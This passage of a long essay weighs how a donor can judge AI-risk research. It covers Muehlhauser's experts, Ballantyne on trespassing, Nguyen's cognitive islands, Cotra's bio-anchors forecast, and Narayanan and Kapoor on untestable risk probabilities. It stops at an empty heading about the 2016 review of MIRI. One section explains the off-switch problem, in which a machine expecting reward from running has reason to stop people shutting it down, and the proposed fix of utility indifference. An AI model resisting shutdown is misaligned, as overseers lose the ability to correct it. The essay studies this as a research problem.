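Muehlhauser's other example was Paul Christiano, who in mid-2012 had just finished his undergraduate degree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was then highly confident of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes very quickly from modest to vastly superhuman ability. Christiano, with help from the researcher Carl Shulman, criticised the case for this in such detail that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser reclassified the speed of takeoff from a "moderately closed question" to an open one. Outsiders had little reason to react to the critique, because Christiano had far fewer credentials than Kelly or Hanson. They also could not read it, because he had made it in conversation and at a whiteboard, and only scattered notes survived.

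Muehlhauser was right that an expert's reasons are better evidence than the verdict alone, for anyone able to check them. But a donor has to take his word that Kelly's argument was bad and Christiano's was good. Christiano also took the danger seriously, which made him closer to an insider than to an outside expert. Some reasons, though, can be checked by anyone. A commenter in the same thread quoted another reassuring argument, that there is almost no reason to build human-like intelligence when people can make it so easily in nine months, and replied that it takes more than twenty years and that the person has to be fed.

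Muehlhauser then imagined that ten of the world's top AI experts spent two weeks with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group with similar concerns, and concluded that AI was not much of a risk. Their main reasons were that they rejected causal functionalism and accepted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Causal functionalism is roughly the view that anything with the right pattern of causes and effects has a mind. In Searle's argument, a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook understands no Chinese. Muehlhauser thought MIRI should become *more* confident in its view if it had tried hard to draw out better objections and got none. Neither of the experts' reasons bears on the danger, since a machine that only behaves as if it understood a plan can still carry it out.

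Commenters objected to this example. One pointed out that "the top ten AI experts" means the people MIRI considers the top ten, and "their primary reasons" means what MIRI takes their reasons to be. Another argued that the example covered only results that would support MIRI. If bad objections count in MIRI's favour, some other result must count against it, but this commenter thought MIRI would probably also find it encouraging if ten experts took it seriously.

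To make this complaint precise, suppose MIRI is 70% sure that its argument is sound. The ten experts have a 10% chance of producing what looks like a serious objection if the argument is sound, and a 60% chance if it is unsound. Hearing no serious objection should then raise MIRI's confidence to 84%, and hearing one should lower it to 28%. These outcomes have probabilities of 75% and 25%, so MIRI's average confidence afterwards is still 70%. To gain 14 points of confidence when the objections are all bad, MIRI must be prepared to lose 42 points when one is serious. Now suppose that MIRI judges the objections itself, and would call them all bad 95% of the time whether or not its argument was sound. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so MIRI should stay at 70% whatever the experts say.

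Muehlhauser later added a qualification that partly answers the complaint. He said that bad arguments from people who had barely engaged did not make him more confident that MIRI was right, because he would expect such arguments whether MIRI was right or wrong. Only a long, serious search for objections would count as evidence. Choosing a neutral person to grade the experts' arguments, before the experts began, would address much of the rest of the complaint.

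Muehlhauser also described a real conversation with Peter Norvig, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Norvig gave little thought to AI risk because he was fairly confident that AI was hundreds of years away, and Muehlhauser did not have time to discuss the disagreement with him. Few people in the field would defend that estimate now. Norvig was as qualified as anyone to say how AI worked in 2013, but that expertise did not make his forecast a good one.

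### Ideas that look easy afterwards

Reviewers who engage seriously may still look for the wrong thing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was about to send some of MIRI's papers to outside academics, and it planned to ask, among other things, how hard the results had been to get. In an email sent beforehand, Yudkowsky argued that difficulty was a poor guide to value. MIRI's director later published the email in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

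Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. At first people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Progress begins when somebody sees a definite problem. A machine that expects to score 100 points if it keeps running and 0 if someone turns it off has a reason to stop them. Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", which in its simplest form gives the machine 100 points for being turned off, so that it has no reason to prefer either outcome. The idea takes a minute to explain, and according to Yudkowsky the original version completely failed. One difficulty is that an indifferent machine also has no reason to keep the switch working. He still counted the proposal as a lot of progress, because a student who has seen it fail knows that there is an open problem and won't build the machine without solving it.

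Yudkowsky expected the techniques that finally make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not spent five years on the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought that when a MIRI solution looked hard, it was a sign that the researchers were still "flailing around" in a subject that confused them. He also thought academics are drawn to problems that yield impressive proofs because such proofs display their intelligence. If he was right, high marks for difficulty might even be a sign that a result is less useful.

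He compared the simple core of causal models, which are diagrams of what causes what, with the complicated results that the computer scientist Judea Pearl later proved about them. Pearl's work is also evidence against this argument, because outsiders did come to recognise its importance, and in 2011 Pearl won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. But they were persuaded by decades of using the ideas, and a funder who needs an answer this year can't wait that long. The funder can sooner ask a reviewer whether anyone had the idea before. That question usually separates a deep simple idea from a trivial one, but it works badly in a field so small that nobody else has worked on the problem.

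Soares described an obstacle that arises earlier, when researchers choose problems. MIRI noticed that the best existing models of reasoning could not handle a reasoner thinking about itself, and it studied this failure in the hope of finding something deeper. He said that choosing which leads to follow depended on mathematical intuition, and that conveying such intuitions to Open Philanthropy had been "really difficult". MIRI also deliberately chose questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, because it expected others to neglect those questions. A specialist in those methods would therefore find the work odd even if the strategy was excellent, and Soares predicted that most outside reviewers would be lukewarm.

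He hoped these intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving its problems or failing to. That was a fair test, so his later conclusion that MIRI's research push had largely failed counts against the intuitions that guided it.

### Why experts may not look

By 2019 some at MIRI doubted that outside criticism was worth much effort. Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher there, answered questions publicly after MIRI had become more careful about sharing its work. He worried very little about losing criticism from people who wouldn't have engaged deeply anyway, and more about losing outsiders such as Christiano, who had made significant contributions to MIRI's research. Even on decision theory, which has its own academic field, he thought MIRI got very little from talking to academics, perhaps because the two groups were asking different questions.

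He cited Holden Karnofsky, who in 2011 had given great weight to people who "ought to know better". After publishing his reasoning in detail for nearly a decade, Karnofsky could hardly think of an unexpected public comment that had raised an important new consideration and changed his views. The useful criticism came from a few people who followed the work closely and usually knew him and his colleagues. Karnofsky acknowledged that this might be his own fault and that the other critics might be right.

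Shlegeris thought that physicists had had time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong, while AI alignment researchers had no such experience. He thought people with different intuitions might do better to work separately for a while and hope that some of them would make enough progress to convince the others. He admitted that by engaging less with its critics MIRI was probably raising the chance that it was completely on the wrong track, but he thought the risk was worth taking. He also said that MIRI did not change its strategy much even after talking to highly engaged people with very different views, although individuals there, himself included, often changed their minds. This last point is the most worrying, because it suggests that anyone who did not already agree with MIRI would find it hard to change its strategy, however well they understood the work.

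Yudkowsky had meanwhile written a general account of when to distrust experts, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He accepts that nobody should expect to out-guess the stock market, because anyone who could spot a mispriced share would make money by correcting it. Many other institutions offer no such reward for correcting mistakes. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he believed was far too tight, at enormous cost to the country. Its policymakers would not have grown rich by improving the policy, and outsiders who saw the mistake could not profit from it. So a mistake that economists had pointed out in public could last for years, and an outsider could side with those economists without being cleverer than the central bank.

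In a smaller example, standard light boxes had not relieved his wife's winter depression, so he filled their home with far more light, which seemed to help. He had found no study that tried this. Researchers are rewarded for publishing, and he saw no reason to assume that somebody had already tested every cheap and obvious idea.

Applied to AI risk, the argument is that a professor gains nothing by spending two weeks on an unfashionable theory about machines that do not exist yet, so the professor's indifference is poor evidence against the theory. This is a good reply to anyone who counts silence as a refutation, but a funder can pay the professor a few thousand dollars to examine the theory. The field's researchers also have incentives, and Lewis's question "How are you better?" applies to them as much as to a central banker.

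### Trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent to judge one field but pass judgement on another where they lack that competence. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions require evidence or skills from several fields, and he calls these "hybridized". The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws on geology, palaeontology, climate science and oceanography, so a specialist who answers it confidently from one of these fields trespasses on the others. The question of whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is at least as mixed, since it involves machine learning, economics, computer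 security and philosophy.

A computer scientist who dismisses the danger might offer either of two defences that Ballantyne considers. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to teach. Ballantyne accepts this defence for astrology, whose practitioners have skills he lacks but no reliable method. He warns, though, that knowing a field is worthless is harder than saying so. Many philosophers from other specialities have told him that a famous problem in his own was a complete waste of time. The second defence is that the outsider's own evidence settles the matter, which is unlikely when informed people are still arguing.

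The third defence is that skills carry over from one field to another. Ballantyne describes an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, in which schoolboys fired a BB gun at a target under water. Some of them had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters moved the target to a different depth, where the same principle applied, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it again. But skills often fail to transfer, and people whose skills have not transferred tend to believe that they have. A machine learning researcher's knowledge of today's systems will carry over to much more capable ones if the same principles govern both, but nobody yet knows how far they do.

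Ballantyne's argument also applies to people in the field. A MIRI mathematician with firm opinions about how governments and markets would respond to advanced AI is trespassing too, and so is a machine learning engineer with firm opinions about consciousness. Ballantyne concludes that almost everybody should be less confident about hybridized questions. He also distinguishes investigating another field's questions, which he thinks is often fine, from holding confident views about them. An economist who spends two weeks reading and then reports a tentative view has done nothing wrong by this standard.

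Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But a justified trespasser must also know how, and to whom, to defer, which means taking the opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. This condition supports Muehlhauser's demand for reviewers who will work through the arguments, but it doesn't settle whose opinions they should take seriously, which is much of what a donor wants to know. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries. A small group that claims the future of AI as its speciality might be squatting on a question that belongs equally to others.

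### Fields that only insiders can assess

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* is about people who need advice from a field that only insiders have the skill to judge. Nguyen calls aeronautical engineering an "obvious" field, because anybody can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. Number theory is "subtle", because a novice can't tell a good proof from machine-made garbage. Laypeople can still trust a subtle field if an obvious one relies on it. They can trust particle physics, for example, because nuclear engineers use it and their reactors work. A subtle field with no such link is a *cognitive island*, where only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen thinks the likeliest examples are morality and art.

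AI risk research is partly connected to established fields. Its proofs use ordinary logic, and its experiments use the same methods as commercial machine learning, which produces systems that anyone can try. Those connections support claims that the research is correct, but not that it is relevant, because no one has yet built the machine that would show whether a safety technique works when it matters most. In the thread under Hurford's post, two commenters who admitted that they were not astronomers argued at length about whether surveys of nearby asteroids had lowered the estimated risk of an impact. They never fully agreed, but they could look up a 1994 paper in *Nature*, catalogues of orbits, and the record of past impacts. Two outsiders arguing about a catastrophe caused by AI have no comparable record.

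If relevance is an island, outsiders are poor judges of it, but insiders are also at risk. Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on an island, because someone with fairly good judgement can find a good adviser and improve. But someone with bad judgement will choose bad advisers, who make it worse. He calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith. For example, a student who slightly overrates one theory of AI picks a mentor who holds it strongly, learns to admire the papers that the mentor admires, and later selects the next students by the same taste. The claim that only insiders can judge relevance therefore implies that no outsider could warn them if their own judgement had drifted.

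Another worry is that outside judgement changes the work it judges. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people who must account for themselves in public will invent reasons the public can accept. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, adds that experts may even stop doing the right thing when they cannot justify it to non-experts. His example is the charity rater Charity Navigator, which for years relied heavily on overhead, the share of donations a charity spends on running itself. Donors found the measure sensible, so charities competed to cut staff and administration, and past a certain point the cuts made them worse at their jobs.

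Karnofsky had made a demand of this kind in 2011, when he suggested that MIRI prove its ability with speech recognition or translation. A paper on proof-checking software, which MIRI's researchers published at a specialist conference, may be an example of O'Neill's milder effect. Soares recalled that the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, so he doubted that Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers could say what it had to do with AI.

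This is a strong argument against funding alignment research by counting conference papers, but a weaker one against paying a few specialists to read the work closely. Nguyen distinguishes opening work to other experts from opening it to the public, which he considers the most intrusive. He also accepts that the benefits of oversight outweigh its harms when the people being overseen are likely to be biased and the overseers are careful. Alignment research selects its members partly by what they believe, so it has some need for oversight.

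### What a crank could say

Someone who is wrong can make all these arguments too. An inventor of perpetual motion machines can say that physicists have not studied the design, that their objections miss the point, that the idea is too simple to impress them and that their careers depend on rejecting it. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) discusses a complaint by the Tumblr user su3su2u1, who was dismayed that most of the effective altruists they knew gave money to MIRI, given its output over the previous decade. MIRI could have answered with Yudkowsky's point that real progress looks unimpressive, but an organisation that had made no progress could have given the same answer. If a sound field and a crank are equally likely to offer a defence, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a donor's view of the field.

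Their response to contrary evidence is more informative. When medical researchers tested Pauling's vitamin treatments and found that they did not have the effects he claimed, he accused the researchers of fraud and careless science. MIRI's record is better. Yudkowsky gave up his confidence in a hard takeoff after a new graduate criticised it, and Soares declared his own research programme largely a failure even though MIRI could have gone on raising money for it. Cranks seldom do either. But both times insiders decided what counted as a good criticism or a failed programme, and Shlegeris's account suggests that critics with a very different outlook had much less effect on MIRI's strategy.

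A donor can also look at how much the defence is meant to cover. A crank usually rejects outside judgement on everything, including the mathematics. MIRI let strangers check its proofs, and when one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found gaps in an argument, Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and a colleague published clarifications. Such checking links the work to neighbouring fields in a way that astrology lacks, and it makes fraud or plain incompetence very unlikely. But a donor could still end up funding able people who prove correct theorems about the wrong problem.

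Pauling's critics could also give patients vitamin C and see what happened. *Inadequate Equilibria* advises people who think they know better than the experts to run experiments, place bets and admit it when they lose. Yudkowsky could do that with light bulbs in one winter. Insiders can test forecasts and techniques meant to work on today's models, but they can't yet test whether a piece of research will prevent a catastrophe. On that question, a donor has no direct way to tell a sound research programme from one run by sincere, capable people who are mistaken.

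## Two other answers: divide the question, or rely on tests

One proposal is to divide the question and ask outside experts only about the parts they know. The claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depends on several smaller claims, as does the claim that a particular technique would prevent one, and some of these smaller claims belong to established disciplines. A donor who cannot tell a sound research programme from a sincere mistake would then not have to leave the whole decision to either insiders or outsiders.

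### How to divide an argument

Whoever is making the argument first writes it out as premises that together imply the conclusion. "AI is dangerous" is too vague to be a premise. A specialist could find evidence for or against a more precise claim, such as "A machine that performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second could do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software". Each premise should also assume the earlier ones are true. Otherwise, an economist asked to estimate what governments would pay for a machine as capable as a person might answer "nothing" because they think such a machine is impossible. The funder would then have learned the economist's opinion about computing instead of public spending.

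The funder then matches each premise to a discipline and asks experts in that discipline a question they can answer. A neuroscientist has no special knowledge of when advanced AI will arrive, but may well know which processes in a neuron affect the signals it sends. If no discipline covers a premise, the funder should mark it as unreviewed rather than give it to an expert in the closest field.

Before any reviewer starts, the authors and a few sceptics record their forecasts of the verdicts. Commenters had complained that MIRI could find encouragement in any result of an outside review. That is harder if the authors forecast an 80% chance that the reviewers would accept a premise, and the reviewers then reject it. A donor who knows nothing about the neighbouring discipline can also use the forecasts to see which side understands it better.

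After the reviews come in, the authors reply, because an outsider who reads a long argument in two weeks will misread some of it. The funder then publishes the questions, forecasts, reviews and replies, along with a list of the premises that nobody reviewed. Leaving out unfavourable reviews would make the results misleading. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of approving a false premise. If the funder asks three reviewers, there is a 2.7% chance that all three will approve it. If the funder asks six and publishes only three favourable reviews whenever it gets at least three, the chance that the false premise will appear to have unanimous support is 26%.

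### Cotra's forecast, premise by premise

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, written for Open Philanthropy, is a good case for trying out dividing the question, because it is already divided into parts and is old enough to check. Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she split this into how much computation the training would need with 2020 methods, and when someone could pay for it.

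For the first half she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and made six guesses, or "biological anchors", about how much computation it took to produce one. The lowest counts everything a single brain computes between birth and the age of 32, about 10²⁸ operations after her adjustments. The highest counts everything animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹. She gave these two 5% and 10% of the weight, and gave 65% to three anchors in between, which combined the brain's processing speed with what researchers knew about how much data neural networks need. She gave another 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

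Divided among disciplines, the forecast looks like this:

| Part | Whom to ask | A question they could answer | Working answer in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's computation | Neuroscientists | How many operations a second would reproduce what neurons do? | Probably 10¹⁵ is enough |
| Training needs | Machine learning researchers | How much experience must a network of that size have? | 10³² to 10³⁷ operations in total, depending on the kind of task |
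| Better algorithms | Machine learning researchers | How fast does the computation needed for a fixed result fall? | It halves every two to three years |
| Price of computation | Chip engineers | How fast will it fall, and when will it stop? | It halves every 2.5 years, until it is a million times cheaper |
| Spending | Economists | What would a company or state pay to train one model? | Doubling every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP |

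Open Philanthropy did ask outsiders about the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts. He estimated the brain's computation mainly by counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thought each neuron probably fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second across all synapses, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second if each signal takes 1 to 100 operations. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He added that he was not a neuroscientist and that the science was far from settled.

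The published notes include details that a single summary number leaves out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019*, Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, called such estimates worthwhile but put the error bars at about ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. He sympathised with the many specialists who say that nobody knows what individual neurons are doing, let alone networks of them. He wished there were a way to get experts to bet on these questions, and suggested giving more weight to people whose own research will fail if they get the answer wrong, though he said he wasn't one of those people. A funder could adopt his suggestion as a general rule for choosing reviewers.

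Jonas's ten orders of magnitude have a limited effect on the date. Cotra's figures implied that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, would at first grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate it gains one order of magnitude every 1.8 years, so ten orders take about 18 years. (They take longer in her model, because she expected growth to slow after 2025.) That is a wide margin, but a donor can still use a forecast of "some time in these two decades".

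Machine learning researchers would have had a harder question. The amount of computation needed for training depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. One sentence may be enough if the task is to answer true-or-false questions about sentences, but learning to carry out a long project may take far more. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and thought this was the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

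Economists could have examined her limit on spending, which she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* questions whether those projects are good guides to 2100, and suggests that her figure of $1 billion for 2025 is too high.

Cotra had already adopted some of the procedure. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she asked for criticism and linked the calculation to a tool that let other people record their own forecasts for each quantity. A folder of public reviews later included one that David Roodman wrote in April 2020.

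### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's combined estimates gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that these estimates were close to her overall view at the time. By 2022, she had moved her median from about 2050 to 2040.

No AI has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so nobody can give the forecast a final score. But the original median now looks far too late. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), puts the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and finds that most of Cotra's premises held up. Progress did come from giant data centres and more computation, and she was about right on how fast spending would grow and prices would fall. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient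 each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

She said in the report that she had worked on this part least. Her main source was a single paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program, AlexNet, had halved every 16 months. She thought progress on a transformative model would be slower, because researchers couldn't aim at it directly as they could at a benchmark, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. The actual halving time was about seven and a half months. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where plenty of easy gains remain, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

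A mistake about a growth rate matters more than a mistake about a starting point, because it compounds. Her figures implied that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the actual factor was 10.7. The largest model of 2020 was roughly twelve orders of magnitude below her central estimates. Growth from 2020 would cover that distance by 2042 at the first rate and by 2032 at the second. When John Crox put the updated numbers into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, the result moved from 2043 to 2030.

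Some readers had spotted the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly guessed that progress would be faster, though he had two more years of data. He also complained that Cotra used fixed numbers for such rates instead of ranges, which would have shown how uncertain the result was. So the procedure might well have caught the error, but only if the funder had asked a specialist to check the algorithms row of the table, which looked like the least interesting one. Most of the argument at the time was about the anchors, which turned out to matter less. According to Alexander, keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the dates.

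*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* disputes that the method was sound apart from one bad number. It argues that you can only divide a question if you understand all the parts, and compares the forecast with a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States. If such an estimate multiplies five numbers, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one of the numbers is pure guesswork, care with the other four does not help. It argues that the anchor based on evolution, which is mostly a count of the computation done by microscopic worms, should have warned everybody that some of the forecast's numbers were guesswork. A commenter added that any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report full of equations, and that the report's author may sincerely reach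 a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy.

The criticism is fair about the date but too harsh about dividing the question. Because Cotra had written down each number separately, Crox could find out which one was wrong and replace it. Nobody can do that with a bare opinion that AI will come soon, even a correct one. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but also defended the model as a way to set limits on the date. But those limits were too narrow. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the current median.

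### What the reviewers leave untouched

Cotra forecasts when a very capable AI will exist. An argument for AI risk also needs a premise about what happens next, such as that the AI's makers would fail to control it, and no discipline has the evidence to settle that. A funder can therefore divide the argument perfectly into questions for different experts and still learn very little about whether its conclusion is true.

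Suppose a conclusion needs four premises. Outside experts review three of them, and nobody can say more about the last than that its probability lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.8. Multiplying the four gives the probability of the conclusion:

| Verdict on the three reviewed premises | Conclusion if the last premise is at 0.05 | Conclusion if it is at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | 0.04 | 0.58 |
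| 0.99 each | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

In every row the higher figure is 16 times the lower one, because 0.8 is 16 times 0.05. Better reviews of the other premises cannot change that ratio. A donor whose reviewers are 99% sure of everything they reviewed still doesn't know whether the conclusion is unlikely or probable.

The last row shows where dividing the question is useful. If one reviewer finds good reason to put a premise at 0.1, the conclusion cannot be more than 6% likely, whatever anyone thinks about control. Outside experts can therefore refute an argument of this kind much more easily than they can establish it, but only if the argument needs every premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones in the meantime. A reviewer who refuted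 one of those possibilities would still have had to address the other.

People can also accept the parts of an argument that were reviewed and still reject its conclusion. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar put skilled forecasters' estimates into Cotra's model, which then gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the forecasters were asked directly for that probability, their median answer was 3.75%. The two numbers may be consistent, because the model still used Cotra's estimate of what training would require, which the forecasters may not have believed. But a donor could report either number as "what the outside experts think".

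### Trusting neither group

Others think all of this gives too much weight to opinion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to rely on evidence that anyone can inspect. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they advise officials to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses. They also see no reason to defer to the AI safety community about AI safety.

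Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but no past case is similar enough to human extinction by AI. We can't infer from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extend the pattern to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that similar calculations for AI, based on the brain's computation, rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

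That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. The most original argument against this defence is that records cannot help with rare disasters. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of ten thousand. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred. Even on those, the more accurate forecaster gains only about 0.01 on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, so the average gain over all events is about 0.0001. Chance moves the scores far more than that, so it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be confident which forecaster was better, or about a trillion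 with the Brier score, another common measure.

The argument is strong, but less so for larger risks. For the logarithmic score, the number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1 divided by the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster gives. If someone never went below 10%, about ten thousand forecasts would be enough to expose them, and a large forecasting website could collect that many. So records may be useless for deciding between 1% and one in a million, but still provide some evidence about a person who thinks every alarming prospect has at least a 10% chance. It would still be unclear whether skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI.

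Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of catastrophe to restrict people's freedom, because they argue that a state owes those people a justification that reasonable people can accept. They do not object to companies and other private decision-makers using such forecasts, or to forecasts that can soon be checked, such as how AI will perform on realistic work or affect employment. A philanthropist making a grant coerces no one, so their case against using expert opinion is much weaker for donors than for legislators.

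The preference for tests still applies to research. A donor who shared it would care more about what a safety technique has been shown to do than about who admires it. If researchers claim that a method detects deception, another team could train some models to deceive and others not to, and see whether the method tells them apart. If a programme had produced only theorems, the donor would give it credit for those but not for improving safety.

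In their latest work, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further and announce a research organisation that will repeatedly test whether AI can do AI research by itself, since many forecasts of explosive progress assume that it will. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think most existing tests use tasks that a computer can mark, and that AI does much worse on long, open-ended ones. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

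So even this test depended on experts reading papers and giving their opinions. The test has value, because judging a finished paper is far easier than predicting the future of AI, and the researchers can repeat the trial with each new generation of models. But anyone who uses a test to measure the quality of research still has to decide whose judgement to trust.

Resolving predictions takes judgement too. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. When she scored them in August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), some were easy to judge. AI systems had solved every problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which she had given them about an 80% chance of solving. But she had given only about a 20% chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics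 or theoretical computer science venue could publish. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told her that it still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. She called the prediction ambiguous, and beaten "in spirit". Overall she thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. That record is evidence about her forecasts of capability, and it suggests that she is still too cautious.

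### Decisions that cannot wait

The obvious objection to relying on tests is that some decisions have to come before them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their 2024 essay that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. Experiments on today's models may also miss the danger. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but the count would only cover current technology, and people are worried about later technology.

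Doubt about forecasts is not by itself a reason to wait. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 billion. The precaution is worth buying if the disaster is more than 0.2% likely. A donor who cannot tell whether the probability is 0.01% or 5% has no more reason to refuse the precaution than to buy it. Alexander makes the same point about Cotra's critics, some of whom concluded from the weaknesses of her model that there was nothing to worry about. The model turned out to be wrong, and correcting it moved the forecast date closer.

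A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be so unsure about the risk and yet confident that restricting AI development would increase it. That seems a fair question. Their own recommendation is easier to defend. They want governments to choose policies that help across the whole range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. In the 2026 essay, they and Bommasani describe this approach as resilience, meaning making society better able to withstand whatever AI systems do, and they treat alignment as one defence among several. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* defends the same approach against a critic who thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restricting what companies may release. It also acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience.

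The advice works less well for a funder of technical research. Some projects are useful whatever the risk, such as better ways to find out why a model made a mistake. Others, including nearly all of MIRI's mathematics, are worth the money mainly if the danger is serious and the approach is right. A donor who waits for tests has in practice decided not to fund these projects, since they will produce nothing to test for years. If a new kind of AI may arrive in three years and the research needs five, the donor must either fund it without evidence or give up on that line of work.

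### Four points of disagreement

The people who would rely on outsiders, insiders, a division of labour or tests disagree about four factual questions.

1. **Can outsiders recognise good work in this field?** Daniel Dewey assumed that AI researchers would know good basic science when they saw it. Yudkowsky expected them to take a simple and important idea for a trivial one. Dividing the argument requires less of outsiders, who have to be good judges only of questions from their own discipline. The academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 had to judge progress and difficulty in a subject they didn't work in, so their verdicts bear on this directly.

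2. **Do people agree more after they have studied the arguments closely?** If they do, a donor should pay a few reviewers for weeks of reading, and can treat the verdict they arrive at as informative. If careful readers end up as far apart as they began, then more reading won't produce a verdict, and the case for waiting for tests gets stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the latter, since there is so little evidence that could change anyone's mind.

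3. **Are outsiders doubtful because they don't know the arguments?** Reviewers can come to agree without becoming more worried. Suppose five of them start at 5%, 10%, 30%, 45% and 60% and all finish at 30%. Study has brought agreement, but the average hasn't moved, so unfamiliarity was not what kept it low. Many insiders would expect it to rise. If it stays put, or falls, they can no longer explain the doubts by saying that outsiders haven't done the reading.

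4. **How well have outside panels judged other speculative technical claims?** Advocates of outside review need a record of panels that were right before the decisive evidence came in. The overall success rate is a poor guide to this. If 95 out of 100 speculative claims are false, a panel that rejects all of them will be right 95% of the time, and will have missed every one of the five that were true.

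## The 2016 outside review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to give MIRI nothing, $1.5 million a year or something in between. It had talked to MIRI's staff for years without finding out whether the research was any good, so it asked academics from outside the field to read some of it. The record is unusually full because Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews and MIRI published the forecasts it had made before seeing them.

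### Who read what

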